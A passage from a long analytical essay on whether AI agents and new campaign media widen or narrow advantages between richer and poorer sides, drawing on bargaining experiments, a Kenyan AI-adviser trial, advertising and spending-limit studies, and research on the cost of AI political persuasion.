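Heavy users often pay by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives September prices per million tokens of $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output with Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 model, and $2 and $10 with the mid-priced Sol. At those rates, writing a million letters of 500 words costs about $350 with Luna and $7,000 with Sol, not counting the instructions. Even the poorer campaign could pay for either, though it could not pay the postage. Long tasks cost much more, because an agent that plans, searches and checks its own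 work uses far more tokens than a letter does.

Flat monthly plans currently favour small users. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reported in June that a $200 ChatGPT subscription could provide usage worth up to $14,000 at per-token prices. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, say that consumers and small businesses still pay for AI mainly through such plans, which vendors subsidise heavily to win customers. An organisation that outgrows its subscription loses the discount, so the subsidy favours the poorer side until it outgrows its own plan.

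The vendor can also take the subsidy away. OpenAI has since lowered the allowance on its $200 plan without lowering the price, a change it attributes to more efficient models. Such a cut will hurt a campaign that relies on one subscription in place of staff more than a campaign that also has staff. Sharp and colleagues make the same point about people with few alternatives, who depend most on agents and so suffer most when the service gets worse.

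### When unequal agents bargain

Bargaining is a convenient test of unequal models because the final price shows who did better. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real cars, electronic goods and properties. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and they had up to thirty rounds to agree.

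To measure the inequality in money, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 cases in which every pairing they studied reached a deal. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, settled on average about 6% below the retail price. Weaker buyers facing the same seller got 3% to 5% off and paid 1% to 2% more than the strong buyer had. Weaker sellers lost much more, giving discounts of 11% to 17% and selling for 7% to 14% less than the strong seller had.

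The seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage than the price, because the goods would cost the seller the same as before. If a car cost the dealer 80% of its retail price, raising the discount from 6% to 17% would cut the dealer's margin from 14% of the retail price to 3%.

The same data suggest that an equal upgrade need not cancel out. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points depending on which model was buying, and DeepSeek-R1 got about 17% off. So two copies of GPT-3.5 would probably have settled on a discount of around 15% or more, compared with 6% for two copies of DeepSeek-R1. Giving both sides the better model seems to have cut the discount by about nine points, which benefits the seller. That figure is rough because it combines two sets of negotiations. If the sellers are large shops and the buyers are their customers, the upgrade adds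 to the richer side's advantage.

Larger models also did better than smaller ones from the same family, both as buyers and as sellers. Weak models also made mistakes that had little to do with haggling. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to pay more than its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1, and these errors were most common when budgets were low. The models are now old, so the exact gaps will have changed. No people took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether someone with a weak agent would notice.

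*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) tested that on 69 Anthropic employees who volunteered. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, such as a snowboard or a bag of ping-pong balls. Each volunteer's agent had $100 to spend and traded with the other agents on the office messaging system without human help. Anthropic ran four versions of the market side by side. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead, and nobody knew which model they had. The volunteers later exchanged the actual goods according to the deals made in one of the all-Opus versions.

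People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so the better model gained a buyer or seller roughly an eighth of the price. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

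The people who got worse deals did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both parties, volunteers gave the Opus deals an average of 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and eleven preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. A group this small can't prove that nobody noticed, and a difference of a few dollars on second-hand goods is easy to overlook. But these people could compare all four results, while ordinary customers would see only one.

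Telling an agent to bargain hard had no detectable effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, so the volunteers couldn't make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions. Anthropic notes that other research has found that users' instructions do matter.

These results weaken one defence of the cancelling argument, which holds that the side that is behind will catch up because it has the most reason to. A side that can't tell it is behind doesn't have that motive. A losing election campaign learns the result but may blame the candidate, and a shopper whose agent overpaid by an eighth may never find out.

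### When the same adviser helps some users and hurts others

Two people with the same model can still get different results. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food restaurants. They gave a random half free, unlimited use of an adviser built on GPT-4 that answered questions over WhatsApp with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got standard business guides, which hardly anyone used. Free access mattered because the least profitable businesses made about $15 a month, less than a $20 subscription.

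On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profits (0.05 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). But the effect differed between businesses that had been doing well beforehand and those that had not. In the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the weaker half did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, and the stronger half may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because the confidence interval for the gain just included zero in an early draft. If both estimates are right, a business that used to earn twice as much as a weaker one would earn about two and a half times as much once both had the adviser.

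Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions, got similar answers and were about equally likely to change something in response, but they chose different suggestions. Weaker owners tended to follow generic advice, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which can cost money without solving the problem. Stronger owners found changes that suited their own business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a car-wash detergent that customers wanted. This explanation is less certain than the split in results, because it rests on an exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers. In their first draft, Otis and colleagues instead attributed the split to weaker owners asking about harder problems.

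Toyama's account of technology as an amplifier needed a case where the same tool multiplied strong users' results by more than weak users' results, and the experiment provides one. It is less clear what would happen if every shop in a town had the adviser. If they all cut prices on its advice, they could all end up poorer.

By contrast, weaker or less experienced workers gained most in two other well-known studies, Noy and Zhang (2023) on professional writing and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) on customer support. Otis and colleagues put the average gains in those studies at roughly half a standard deviation, and the confidence interval from their own study in Kenya rules out an average effect that large.

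The best explanation for the conflict is that the tasks were different. Many customer support questions have a known good answer, and a new employee who doesn't know it can send the one the AI suggests. This brings the worst replies up to the AI's standard, while the best employees, who already knew the answer, have little to gain. A shop owner who asks how to make more money gets several suggestions, some useful and some harmful, and has to choose one and carry it out. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research, *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*, also concludes that the value of open-ended advice depends on the user's judgment.

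The studies also differ in other ways. The employees worked under supervisors on tasks that someone else had set, while the Kenyan owners worked on their own, and writing quality is a different outcome from profit. None of the three studies gave the same people both kinds of task, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. It may also apply less to models newer than GPT-4, which dates from March 2023. A model that examined a shop's accounts and ranked its own suggestions would take over some of the judgment that the owners had to supply, making an open task more like a closed one for weak users.

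Sharp and colleagues note that weaker workers gained most in studies where people used AI as an aid. They think it far from clear that this would still hold if agents ran whole processes with little human input.

Most contests include both kinds of task. Translating a flyer into good Spanish is a closed task, and a cheap model can bring the poorer campaign level with the richer one. Deciding which neighbourhoods should get the flyer is an open task. A campaign with an experienced manager may gain more from the same model, while one with an inexperienced manager may act on a plausible suggestion that wastes a tenth of its budget.

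### What the tool can work with

Claude's free plan lets users connect their own apps and tools, as the $200 plan does, but how useful the connection is depends on the data they have. An agent with a decade of voter contacts, donation records and past test results can answer questions that the same agent can't answer for a first-time candidate. Sharp and colleagues expect this kind of difference, together with the model's intelligence, to matter most for inequality. They also describe a possible feedback loop in business, in which a dominant firm's data improve its agents, better agents attract more customers, and the customers generate more data.

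Cloud providers, software platforms and banks decide which agents may connect to their systems and on what terms, so the user doesn't always control these connections. A small firm may have a capable agent that can't place an order or open a file because a platform blocks it.

Access can remain unequal even when anyone can download a model. Users no longer depend on a vendor, but they need computers to run the model and engineers to maintain it, and richer organisations have more of both. Paying a vendor to run the model avoids those costs but gives users less control, since the vendor decides when to change the model and may not let customers adapt it to their own data.

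### When extra computing stops paying

The gap between a $20 plan and a $200 plan matters only if the extra use improves the result. Suppose an agent solves a problem with probability q each time it tries, the tries are independent, and the user can recognise a correct solution. The chance of solving it in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose one side gets ten tries and the other a hundred, the same ratio as the weekly allowances on Claude's Pro and Ultra plans. If q, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 50%, the poorer side succeeds 99.9% of the time and the richer side practically always, so the extra ninety tries add almost nothing. If q is 1%, the poorer side succeeds about 10% of the time and the richer side 63%. If q is 0.01%, both nearly always fail, but the richer side is still ten times as likely to succeed, which matters if one success wins everything.

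This fits the studies that Sharp and colleagues cite, in which adding agents helped more on harder tasks. As models improve, q rises and problems move from the second case to the first. A cheap plan then becomes good enough for tasks where heavy spending used to help, and heavy spending starts to help on problems that nobody could solve before.

Two of the assumptions often fail. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred tries may help no more than a few independent ones. Studies cited by Sharp and colleagues found that returns can fall sharply when agents are very alike, while groups that mix different models, tools and roles can keep improving. This favours a user who can pay for several vendors' models, or who knows how to give one model different roles.

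The other weak assumption is that the user can tell which attempts succeeded. A hundred attempts at a computer program are useful because tests show which ones work. A campaign with a hundred slogans has to pay for an audience to find out which one works on voters, and without that test the extra slogans help neither side much.

Sharp and colleagues suggest that where returns taper off, a good-enough tier may serve most basic uses, even if the best systems keep an advantage. Such a tier is enough for an activity with an absolute payoff, such as writing a will. In a contest, the tool also has to hold up against the rival's. Haiku was able to sell a bicycle, but it got $27 less than Opus. A free tier therefore restores equality only if returns flatten before its limits and the remaining gap is too small to affect who wins. The second condition is hardest to meet where the contest is highly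 decisive.

### Questions to ask about a particular case

Someone judging a claim of equal access can usually get answers to these questions from the two sides, or from a small trial.

1. Which model does each side use, and on which plan? The vendor's name isn't enough, since its free and $500 plans are very different products. If the weaker side uses a cheaper model, ask whether it lacks the money or doesn't know what the better one would do for it.

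2. Would ten times as much computing change the result? One way to find out is to give the tool a typical task once, then ten times, and have someone who knows the work pick the best answer without knowing which batch it came from. If the ten tries produce nothing better, differences in allowance probably don't matter.

3. Does the task have a known good answer? If it does, the tool will probably help the less skilled side more. If it doesn't, find out who on each side chooses among the suggestions, and how good their past choices were.

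4. What can each side's tool reach? Compare the records and software it can use, and check whether a platform or a rival controls access to any of them.

5. How would the losing side find out that it was losing? A side that sees its rival's results can respond by paying for a better model or hiring help. If it sees only its own results, as most of the people in Anthropic's market would have in ordinary life, the gap may last even when closing it would be cheap.

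6. Do the advantages all belong to the richer side? A poor campaign with one gifted volunteer may get more from a $20 plan than a rich campaign gets from a department that distrusts the technology. In that case, unequal access can level the contest.

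## Election campaigns: what money and new media have done

Candidates who spend more usually get more votes, but that alone doesn't show that money wins votes. Donors like to back winners, so popular candidates would attract more money and more votes even if advertising had no effect. Spending can also look less effective than it is, because candidates who are falling behind may spend heavily to catch up. To find out what a campaign tool does for rich and poor candidates, we need cases in which something other than popularity determined who advertised more.

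### What a lead in advertising is worth

American regulators assign nearly every county to a single television market, and cable companies must carry that market's local stations. Campaigns buy advertising for whole markets, so neighbouring counties in different markets can see very different amounts of it. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) compared such neighbours within the same state for the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012.

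Fayette and Shelby counties in Illinois, for example, are both rural, with about 22,000 people each and similar incomes. Fayette belongs to the St. Louis television market, and Shelby to one centred on three smaller cities. In the sixty days before the 2008 election, stations in the St. Louis market aired thousands of presidential advertisements, while stations in Shelby's market aired fewer than twenty. St. Louis stations also serve Missouri, where the race was close, so people in Fayette saw many advertisements meant for Missouri voters.

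In the raw figures, ten extra advertisements per adult go with a rise in turnout of about 0.2 percentage points. The difference almost disappears in comparisons between neighbouring counties, which suggests that campaigns were advertising in places and years where turnout would have been higher anyway.

Advertising affected whom people voted for. When adults in a county saw about 22 more advertisements for one presidential candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin grew by about half a percentage point. In 2008 the average adult saw about 45 advertisements for Barack Obama and almost 30 for John McCain. Spenkuch and Toniatti calculate that cutting Obama's advertising to McCain's level would have narrowed the gap by more than half a million votes, which was too few to change the result that year but could decide a close election. They put the cost of each vote won at about $170.

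Part of the effect came from a change in who voted. Spenkuch and Toniatti also compared registered Democrats and Republicans living near a market border, using a regression discontinuity, a method that looks for a sudden jump at a dividing line. Republicans near the borders were more likely to vote than Democrats, but the gap was almost two percentage points smaller on the side where people saw about twenty more advertisements favouring the Democrat. Total turnout barely changed, because gains among one party's supporters offset losses among the other's.

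Minds are hard to change in presidential elections because nearly everyone already has a view of the candidates. Similar comparisons give larger effects in other American races between 2000 and 2018. The table shows how much a lead of 100 airings in the last two months added to a candidate's share of the two-party vote, and how large a lead would add a full point if the effect grew in proportion to the lead. The ranges come from running the comparison with all counties and with border counties only.

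| Office | Gain from a lead of 100 airings (percentage points) | Lead needed to gain one point |
|---|---|---|
| President | about 0.02 | about 5,000 airings |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 | 1,700–2,500 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | 1,100–1,700 |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 | 1,100–1,250 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | 400–500 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | about 290 |

Voters know much less about the candidates for lower offices. In surveys between 2006 and 2018, nearly half of respondents could not place House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative. An advertisement for a candidate for state treasurer may be the only thing a voter hears about that person. The difference in advertising's effect between offices also suggests that persuasion matters more than the turnout result implies, because advertisements that only brought a party's supporters to the polls would help all its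 candidates about equally.

### When both campaigns advertise more

These estimates are all based on a candidate's lead in advertising, meaning the number of advertisements for that candidate minus the number for the other. If both campaigns buy another thousand airings, the lead stays the same, and so does the predicted result. Campaigns tend to match each other's advertising, and in most kinds of race the two parties' totals are close to balanced on average. So a good part of the $2.75 billion that American campaigns spent on television advertisements in 2015 and 2016 must have gone to offsetting the other side's advertisements.

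A tool that multiplies both sides' advertising widens the gap between them. If a tool had instead let each presidential campaign in 2008 reach the average adult twenty more times, Obama's lead would have stayed at about 15 advertisements per adult. Doubling both totals, to 90 and 60, would have raised his lead to 30 and the resulting gain in his margin from about a third of a point to about two-thirds.

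A vote costs roughly $200 in Senate races. At that price, the $800,000 lead in the running example is worth 4,000 votes, and doubling the effect of every dollar raises that to 8,000.

This is how the difference form behaves, but the researchers chose to measure leads, so the match doesn't show that elections follow it. The evidence on diminishing returns is more informative. Under the ratio form, an extra advertisement counts for half as much when both sides already have twice as many. Spenkuch and Toniatti instead found roughly constant returns, and in the wider set of races returns fell only at very high volumes. Television advertising therefore looks closer to the difference form, in which doubling both sides' advertising helps the richer side. Saturation would help the poorer side, but it seems to set in too late to matter at the volumes campaigns usually buy. A tool that multiplied advertising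 tenfold would take campaigns well beyond any observed volume, and saturation might matter more there.

### British campaigns from 1857 to 2017

The American figures cover less than two decades of one medium. *It Takes Money to Make MPs* (Cagé and Dewitte, 2025) covers British general elections through the spread of newspapers, radio, television and the internet. Britain has required candidates to report their expenses since 1854 and has limited those expenses since the 1885 election. The surviving reports cover more than 35,000 candidates and every general election from 1857 to 2017 except 1918.

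Campaigns became much cheaper over that time. In the 1860s and 1870s the average candidate spent as much as 27 households earned in a year, compared with less than a fifth of one household's annual earnings in recent elections. Victorian candidates spent most of their money on staff, including voters whom they hired as messengers and gave almost nothing to do. Modern candidates spend about 85% on advertising and unsolicited material such as leaflets.

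Votes nevertheless came to follow money more closely. Cagé and Dewitte compared the same candidate's results in different elections to remove the effect of lasting advantages such as charm. A candidate whose share of all spending in the constituency was one percentage point higher got about 1.1% more votes, if abstention stayed the same. In an average constituency, that is about 119 votes for €905. Without this comparison, the figure is more than 2%, so about half of the raw link comes from lasting differences between candidates. Cagé and Dewitte still treat the 1.1% as a correlation, because a candidate's popularity can change from one election to the next.

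The link was weakest in 1886 and almost ten times as strong at its peak in 1997. It dropped suddenly in 2001, perhaps because national parties had begun to run local campaigns from the centre, which overshadowed candidates' own spending. Even then it remained strong by historical standards.

To test whether new media had strengthened the link between spending and votes, Cagé and Dewitte used a pause in the spread of local commercial radio. The government stopped licensing new stations in 1976 and resumed in 1980. Local radio reached 89 constituencies shortly before the pause and 39 otherwise similar ones only after it. At the 1979 election, an extra percentage point of spending share was associated with 0.3% more votes in places without local radio and 1.2% more in places with full coverage.

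Suppose two equally popular candidates account for 60% and 40% of the spending. These figures imply that the bigger spender gets about 51.5% of their combined vote without local radio and about 56% with it.

Neither candidate bought this advantage, since Britain bans political advertising on radio and television and both had the same local stations. Cagé and Dewitte think the stations amplified the campaigns, because journalists covered and discussed local campaigning and fundraising. A candidate who could pay for more campaigning gave them more to report. Local radio therefore seems to have raised decisiveness, which favours the richer side under both the ratio and the difference form. This is a rare real example of equal access to a medium widening a gap, although the evidence comes from one pair of elections and about fifteen stations.

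Broadband seems to have worked in the same way. The share of British households with a connection rose from 6% in 2003 to 74% in 2011, faster in some places than in others. Cagé and Dewitte used differences in rainfall to predict where more homes would have broadband, since rainfall affected its spread but has no obvious connection with how well money wins votes. Between 2005 and 2010, spending and votes were more closely linked in places with more broadband. This test is more fragile than the one for radio, because it fails if rain affected the elections in some other way.

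### Equalization or normalization

Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether the internet makes party competition fairer. According to the "equalization" view, cheap communication lets small parties and unknown candidates reach voters they could not afford to reach before. According to the "normalization" view, the big parties bring their money, staff and existing audiences online and soon dominate there too.

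Both views fit what happened in Britain. The average number of candidates per constituency peaked at 6.2 in 2010, and Cagé and Dewitte credit the internet with making it easier to stand. In the same period, money mattered more where more people were online. The internet may have helped people to stand without improving their chances of winning.

Newcomers have gained more from new media in other places. Cagé and Dewitte cite research showing that the spread of free mail delivery in the United States in the late nineteenth century helped candidates from lesser-known parties, as did radio advertising in Mexico. Maria Petrova, Ananya Sen and Pinar Yildirim found that joining Twitter increased donations to candidates for Congress who had never held a seat there, though only by a few per cent, and barely changed donations to experienced politicians. Erika Franklin Fowler and colleagues found that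 a much wider range of American candidates advertised on Facebook than on television in 2018, especially in races for lower offices.

Whether a new medium helps newcomers seems to depend largely on how candidates get reach. Mexican parties can't buy airtime, because the electoral authority allocates it. Free mail delivery likewise put every household within reach at little cost. British law has deliberately provided similar reach since 1918 by letting each candidate send one leaflet to every voter without paying postage. That leaflet may be the whole campaign for a candidate with no money, but it adds little to a well-funded one. Equal reach of this kind is like the free output in the running example, which helps the poorer side under the ratio form and changes nothing under the difference form.

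How much Twitter helps a candidate also depends on how much donors already know about them. Donors can learn something new from a first-time candidate's posts, but little from those of a long-serving member of Congress, whom they already know. The advantage is likely to shrink as a newcomer becomes better known, and it may shrink for everyone once all the candidates have accounts.

Candidates can buy Facebook advertising in small amounts, which removes the entry cost that kept many of them off television. But they still pay for reach, so a bigger budget buys more of it. In experiments that Cagé and Dewitte cite, Facebook advertisements may have helped voters remember candidates' names but did not make the candidates more popular.

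Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Evidence for equalization often concerns who runs for office, who advertises and who attracts donations, while the British evidence for normalization concerns votes. An increase in the number of candidates is therefore weak evidence that a medium makes the contest more equal.

### The cost of testing advertisements

A candidate who can reach voters still needs a message that works, and finding one costs money. Before the 2018 and 2020 elections, dozens of Democratic and left-leaning campaigns paid the company Swayable to test their video advertisements in online experiments. Participants watched either a campaign's advertisement or an unrelated public service announcement, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The tests covered 617 advertisements. The average advertisement raised support by 2.3 points in 2018.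 In 2020, it raised support by 0.8 points in the presidential race and 1.2 points in other races.

Testing is worthwhile only if some advertisements are much better than others. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects the published analysis of these tests, reports that the standard deviation of the true effects was 1.4 points in 2018, and in 2020 was 0.3 points for the presidency and 0.5 points for other offices. That is roughly half the average effect, so advertisements 50% more effective than average are not unusual. Campaigns could not easily have picked the best ones by judgment. Features that theories of persuasion emphasise, such as tone or the person delivering the message, explained at most 39% of the variation in effects on voting, and features that worked in one election often failed in another.

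Testing works like an entry cost, and the Swayable results give a rough estimate of its benefit. If a campaign makes five advertisements whose effects have a spread of half the average, and tests them well enough to identify the best one, that one will be about 1.6 times as effective as a typical advertisement. Suppose this costs $100,000, which only the richer campaign in the running example can afford. Its remaining $800,000 then has the same effect as nearly $1.3 million spent on typical advertisements, and under the ratio form with r = 1 its chance of winning rises from 90% to about 93%.

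On these assumptions, testing is worth buying only if it costs less than about 37% of a campaign's budget, which is $37,000 for the poorer campaign and more than $330,000 for the richer one. If the cost fell to $20,000, both would test, and the richer candidate's chance would be about 92%. If testing were free, both would get the same multiplier and the chance would return to 90%. Cheap testing can remove the advantage that expensive testing created, but it can't raise the poorer candidate's chance above what the original budgets gave. Under the difference form, it can't even remove that advantage, because the multiplier enlarges the richer candidate's lead.

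Simulations using the Swayable results suggest that campaigns with media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million should spend 10% to 13% of them on making and testing advertisements. The best-funded campaigns would then spend about $50 less per vote won than the small ones. These figures assume that the advertisements that do best in a survey also do best in a real campaign. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly on many advertisements, and the two settings are very different. An advertisement's effect right after someone watches it in a survey is about a hundred times its effect in a real campaign.

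### Spending limits as a remedy

If money buys larger leads and better-tested messages, one remedy is to limit it. Che and Gale showed that, in theory, a cap can increase total spending by keeping the weaker side competing. There is evidence from three countries on how caps have worked in practice.

Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2017), in *Money and Politics*, studied a 2015 Brazilian law that limited spending in mayoral elections. The limit was R$100,000 (about $30,000) or 70% of the most any candidate had spent in that municipality at the previous election, whichever was higher. An inflation adjustment raised the flat limit by 8% and the percentage limits by 34%. As a result, two municipalities whose biggest spenders had spent almost the same amount in 2012 could have limits of about R$108,000 and R$134,000 in 2016. Municipalities just above and just below the point where the 70% rule took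 over were otherwise alike, so differences between their elections probably came from the limits.

Avis and colleagues estimate that a 25% lower spending limit increases the number of candidates by 9%, or about one extra candidate in every four towns. It also reduces the average candidate's wealth by 40% and the re-election rate by 11 percentage points. They explain these effects with a ratio-form contest model, in which a cap holds back the candidates who raise money most easily and so encourages others to run. The published version, also called *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022), finds effects in the same direction but no significant short-run improvement in education or health under the winners.

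In *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?* (2016), Fouirnaies studied British elections from 1885 to 2010. The spending limit depends on the number of voters and on whether a constituency is a county, which is usually more rural, or a borough. Parliament changed the formula twelve times, and some changes affected counties and boroughs differently, so Fouirnaies could compare the two. For every £100,000 added to the limit, in 2018 prices, the average campaign cost £43,000 more and 0.3 fewer candidates stood. The proportion of candidates from the upper class rose by 10 percentage points, and incumbents' shares of money and votes each rose by roughly 10 to 15 points.

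An increase of £100,000 is very large, since the average limit in the period was about £38,000. If the effects are proportional, a more ordinary increase of £10,000 would add between one and one and a half points to an incumbent's vote. The parties did not benefit equally. For each £1 rise in the limit, Conservative and Liberal candidates spent about 70 pence more on average, and Labour candidates only 30 pence more. In the published version, *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (2020), which extends the data to 2019, higher limits again mainly hurt Labour candidates, and advertising accounts for most of the extra cost.

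French evidence complicates the case for spending limits. *Spending Limits, Public Funding, and Election Outcomes* (Broberg, Pons and Tricaud, 2022) compares places just above and just below a population threshold. Above it, candidates face a spending limit but can also have the state reimburse their campaign expenses. In departmental council elections, these rules made races more competitive, helped new candidates and the previous runner-up, and reduced how often incumbents won. The researchers attribute these effects to the reimbursement, not the limit. They attribute the lack of similar effects in municipal elections to higher spending, diminishing returns and a different voting system.

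These results are compatible if a limit's effect depends on whether it constrains the richer side. Avis and colleagues studied a new cap well below what leading candidates had been spending. British candidates spent on average 73% of their limit between 1885 and 1911 but only 33% between 2001 and 2017, so a somewhat tighter limit would have left many recent candidates unaffected. Reimbursement instead helps by giving money to candidates who don't have enough.

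Spending limits can also change the effect of a new tool. If a cap holds two campaigns to the same budget, a tool that doubles the effect of every dollar cancels out under either formula, because neither side has a lead to enlarge. If the cap is so high that only the richer side could reach it, the tool works much as it would without a cap.

### Verdict

New campaign media and methods that are open to both sides have tended to increase the richer side's advantage, mostly by small amounts. The most direct evidence comes from local radio in Britain, where every candidate in an area had the same stations and money still came to matter more. The evidence that a tool that multiplies both sides' advertising would also favor the richer side is less direct, since nobody has observed two campaigns before and after they both got one. That conclusion depends on the returns to television advertising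 staying nearly constant at higher volumes.

The main exception is a medium that lets unknown candidates reach voters for free, which can level the contest. The effects of advertising cancel out when both sides add the same amount, or when a cap holds them to the same budget. Even where a tool amplifies a richer candidate's advantage, it will seldom change who wins a presidential election, where 22 extra advertisements per adult add only half a point to the margin. It can matter more in races for lower offices, where voters know little about the candidates and a few hundred airings can add a point.

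## AI persuasion in politics: cheap messages, costly audiences

A political message can change a vote only if the voter receives it and then accepts it, a distinction the political scientist John Zaller drew in 1992. AI has made persuasive messages very cheap to write, and it can answer a voter's objections one by one. But campaigns still have to get voters to see the messages or start the conversation. If campaigns spend most of their money on reaching voters, the gap between two rivals with the same AI may stay about the same.

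### How persuasive AI is once someone is listening

Hackenburg and colleagues matched AI against elite debaters and other groups of people. Listeners rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each human group moved listeners' ratings, compared with listeners who had chatted about something neutral, and how much further the AI moved them.

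| Human persuaders | Points they moved listeners | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They put more facts into their messages afterwards, but their one-point gain could easily be chance. In the first two experiments, no human beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

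The AI seems to win by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. The average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across all the human and AI groups, the number of such claims strongly predicted persuasion.

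Hackenburg and colleagues paid the canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation. A poorer campaign that could never hire such canvassers can now use a more persuasive AI for a few pence.

Chatbots' advantage over a good video is less clear. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with the videos that campaigns and advocates already use, in two experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others discussed the same policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. It made no difference whether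 the chatbot introduced itself as a human or an AI.

The second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, a newer Claude model and three issues, one of them argued from the conservative side. The advertisements did slightly better than the chatbot on the five-point scale, but the two did equally well when the researchers counted only who supported the policy.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues' chatbot wrote about 260 to 280 words in a whole conversation, fewer than the AI in the British experiments wrote in a single reply. If writing more persuades more, their chatbot was using little of its advantage. Their models were also older, and a professionally made video is harder to beat than a stranger typing.

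When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had become too small to detect. A campaign that wants the full effect on election day has to hold its conversations shortly beforehand, when its rivals also want voters' attention and advertising costs more.

### What a persuaded voter costs

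Chen and colleagues then tried to recruit people to talk to their chatbot through advertisements on Meta's platforms, first without payment and then with an offer of $1. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website that pays people to join research studies. For comparison, they estimated the cost of persuading people with unskippable YouTube advertisements. Judging by the effect that remained after a month in the first experiment, a conversation persuaded about one person in twenty.

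| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per persuaded voter | Votes gained from a large audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000 from 42 million viewers in a month |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 | no estimate |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement plus $1 | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000 if half of American adults saw it |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500 from all 110,000 American users |

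Chatbots look cheaper than video advertisements, but the comparison depends on how much of each method's effect survives outside a survey. People in an experiment have to watch the video, but at home they may look away. Chen and colleagues asked twelve experts how much of the video's effect would remain. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used 1% for advertisements and assumed that chatbots would keep their whole effect. At 14%, an advertisement would persuade a voter for about $7, less than any chatbot in the table.

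The low figure for advertisements is probably close to the truth. It matches the hundredfold drop between survey and campaign effects in the American evidence on television, where a vote costs $170 to $200. The assumption about chatbots is much less certain. Chen and colleagues noticed from the transcripts that people who came through Meta engaged less than the Prolific participants on whom the estimate is based. If a real conversation had half the effect of an experimental one, the cost would rise to between $96 and $148, eliminating the saving.

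Chen and colleagues also conclude that chatbots are harder to scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with the $1 offer, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If the chatbot changed one mind in twenty, it would gain one vote for every 2,300 people who saw the advertisement, about the same as YouTube's one in 2,000. But a campaign can show the same person a YouTube advertisement again, while people who have ignored one invitation to talk politics with a chatbot will probably ignore the next.

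### Can the richer side buy a better persuader?

The computing for one of these conversations cost about five cents. A model ten times as expensive would add only 45 cents to the $3.68 that a conversation cost through Meta, so both campaigns can afford the best model on the market, and it may well be worth the extra money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested two models on the same task in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82, though each figure has a margin of error of about 0.2.

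Good instructions for a model cost even less. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and other colleagues found that the right instructions made a model up to 27% more persuasive. Other researchers have since reused the best of those instructions, and a campaign could do the same.

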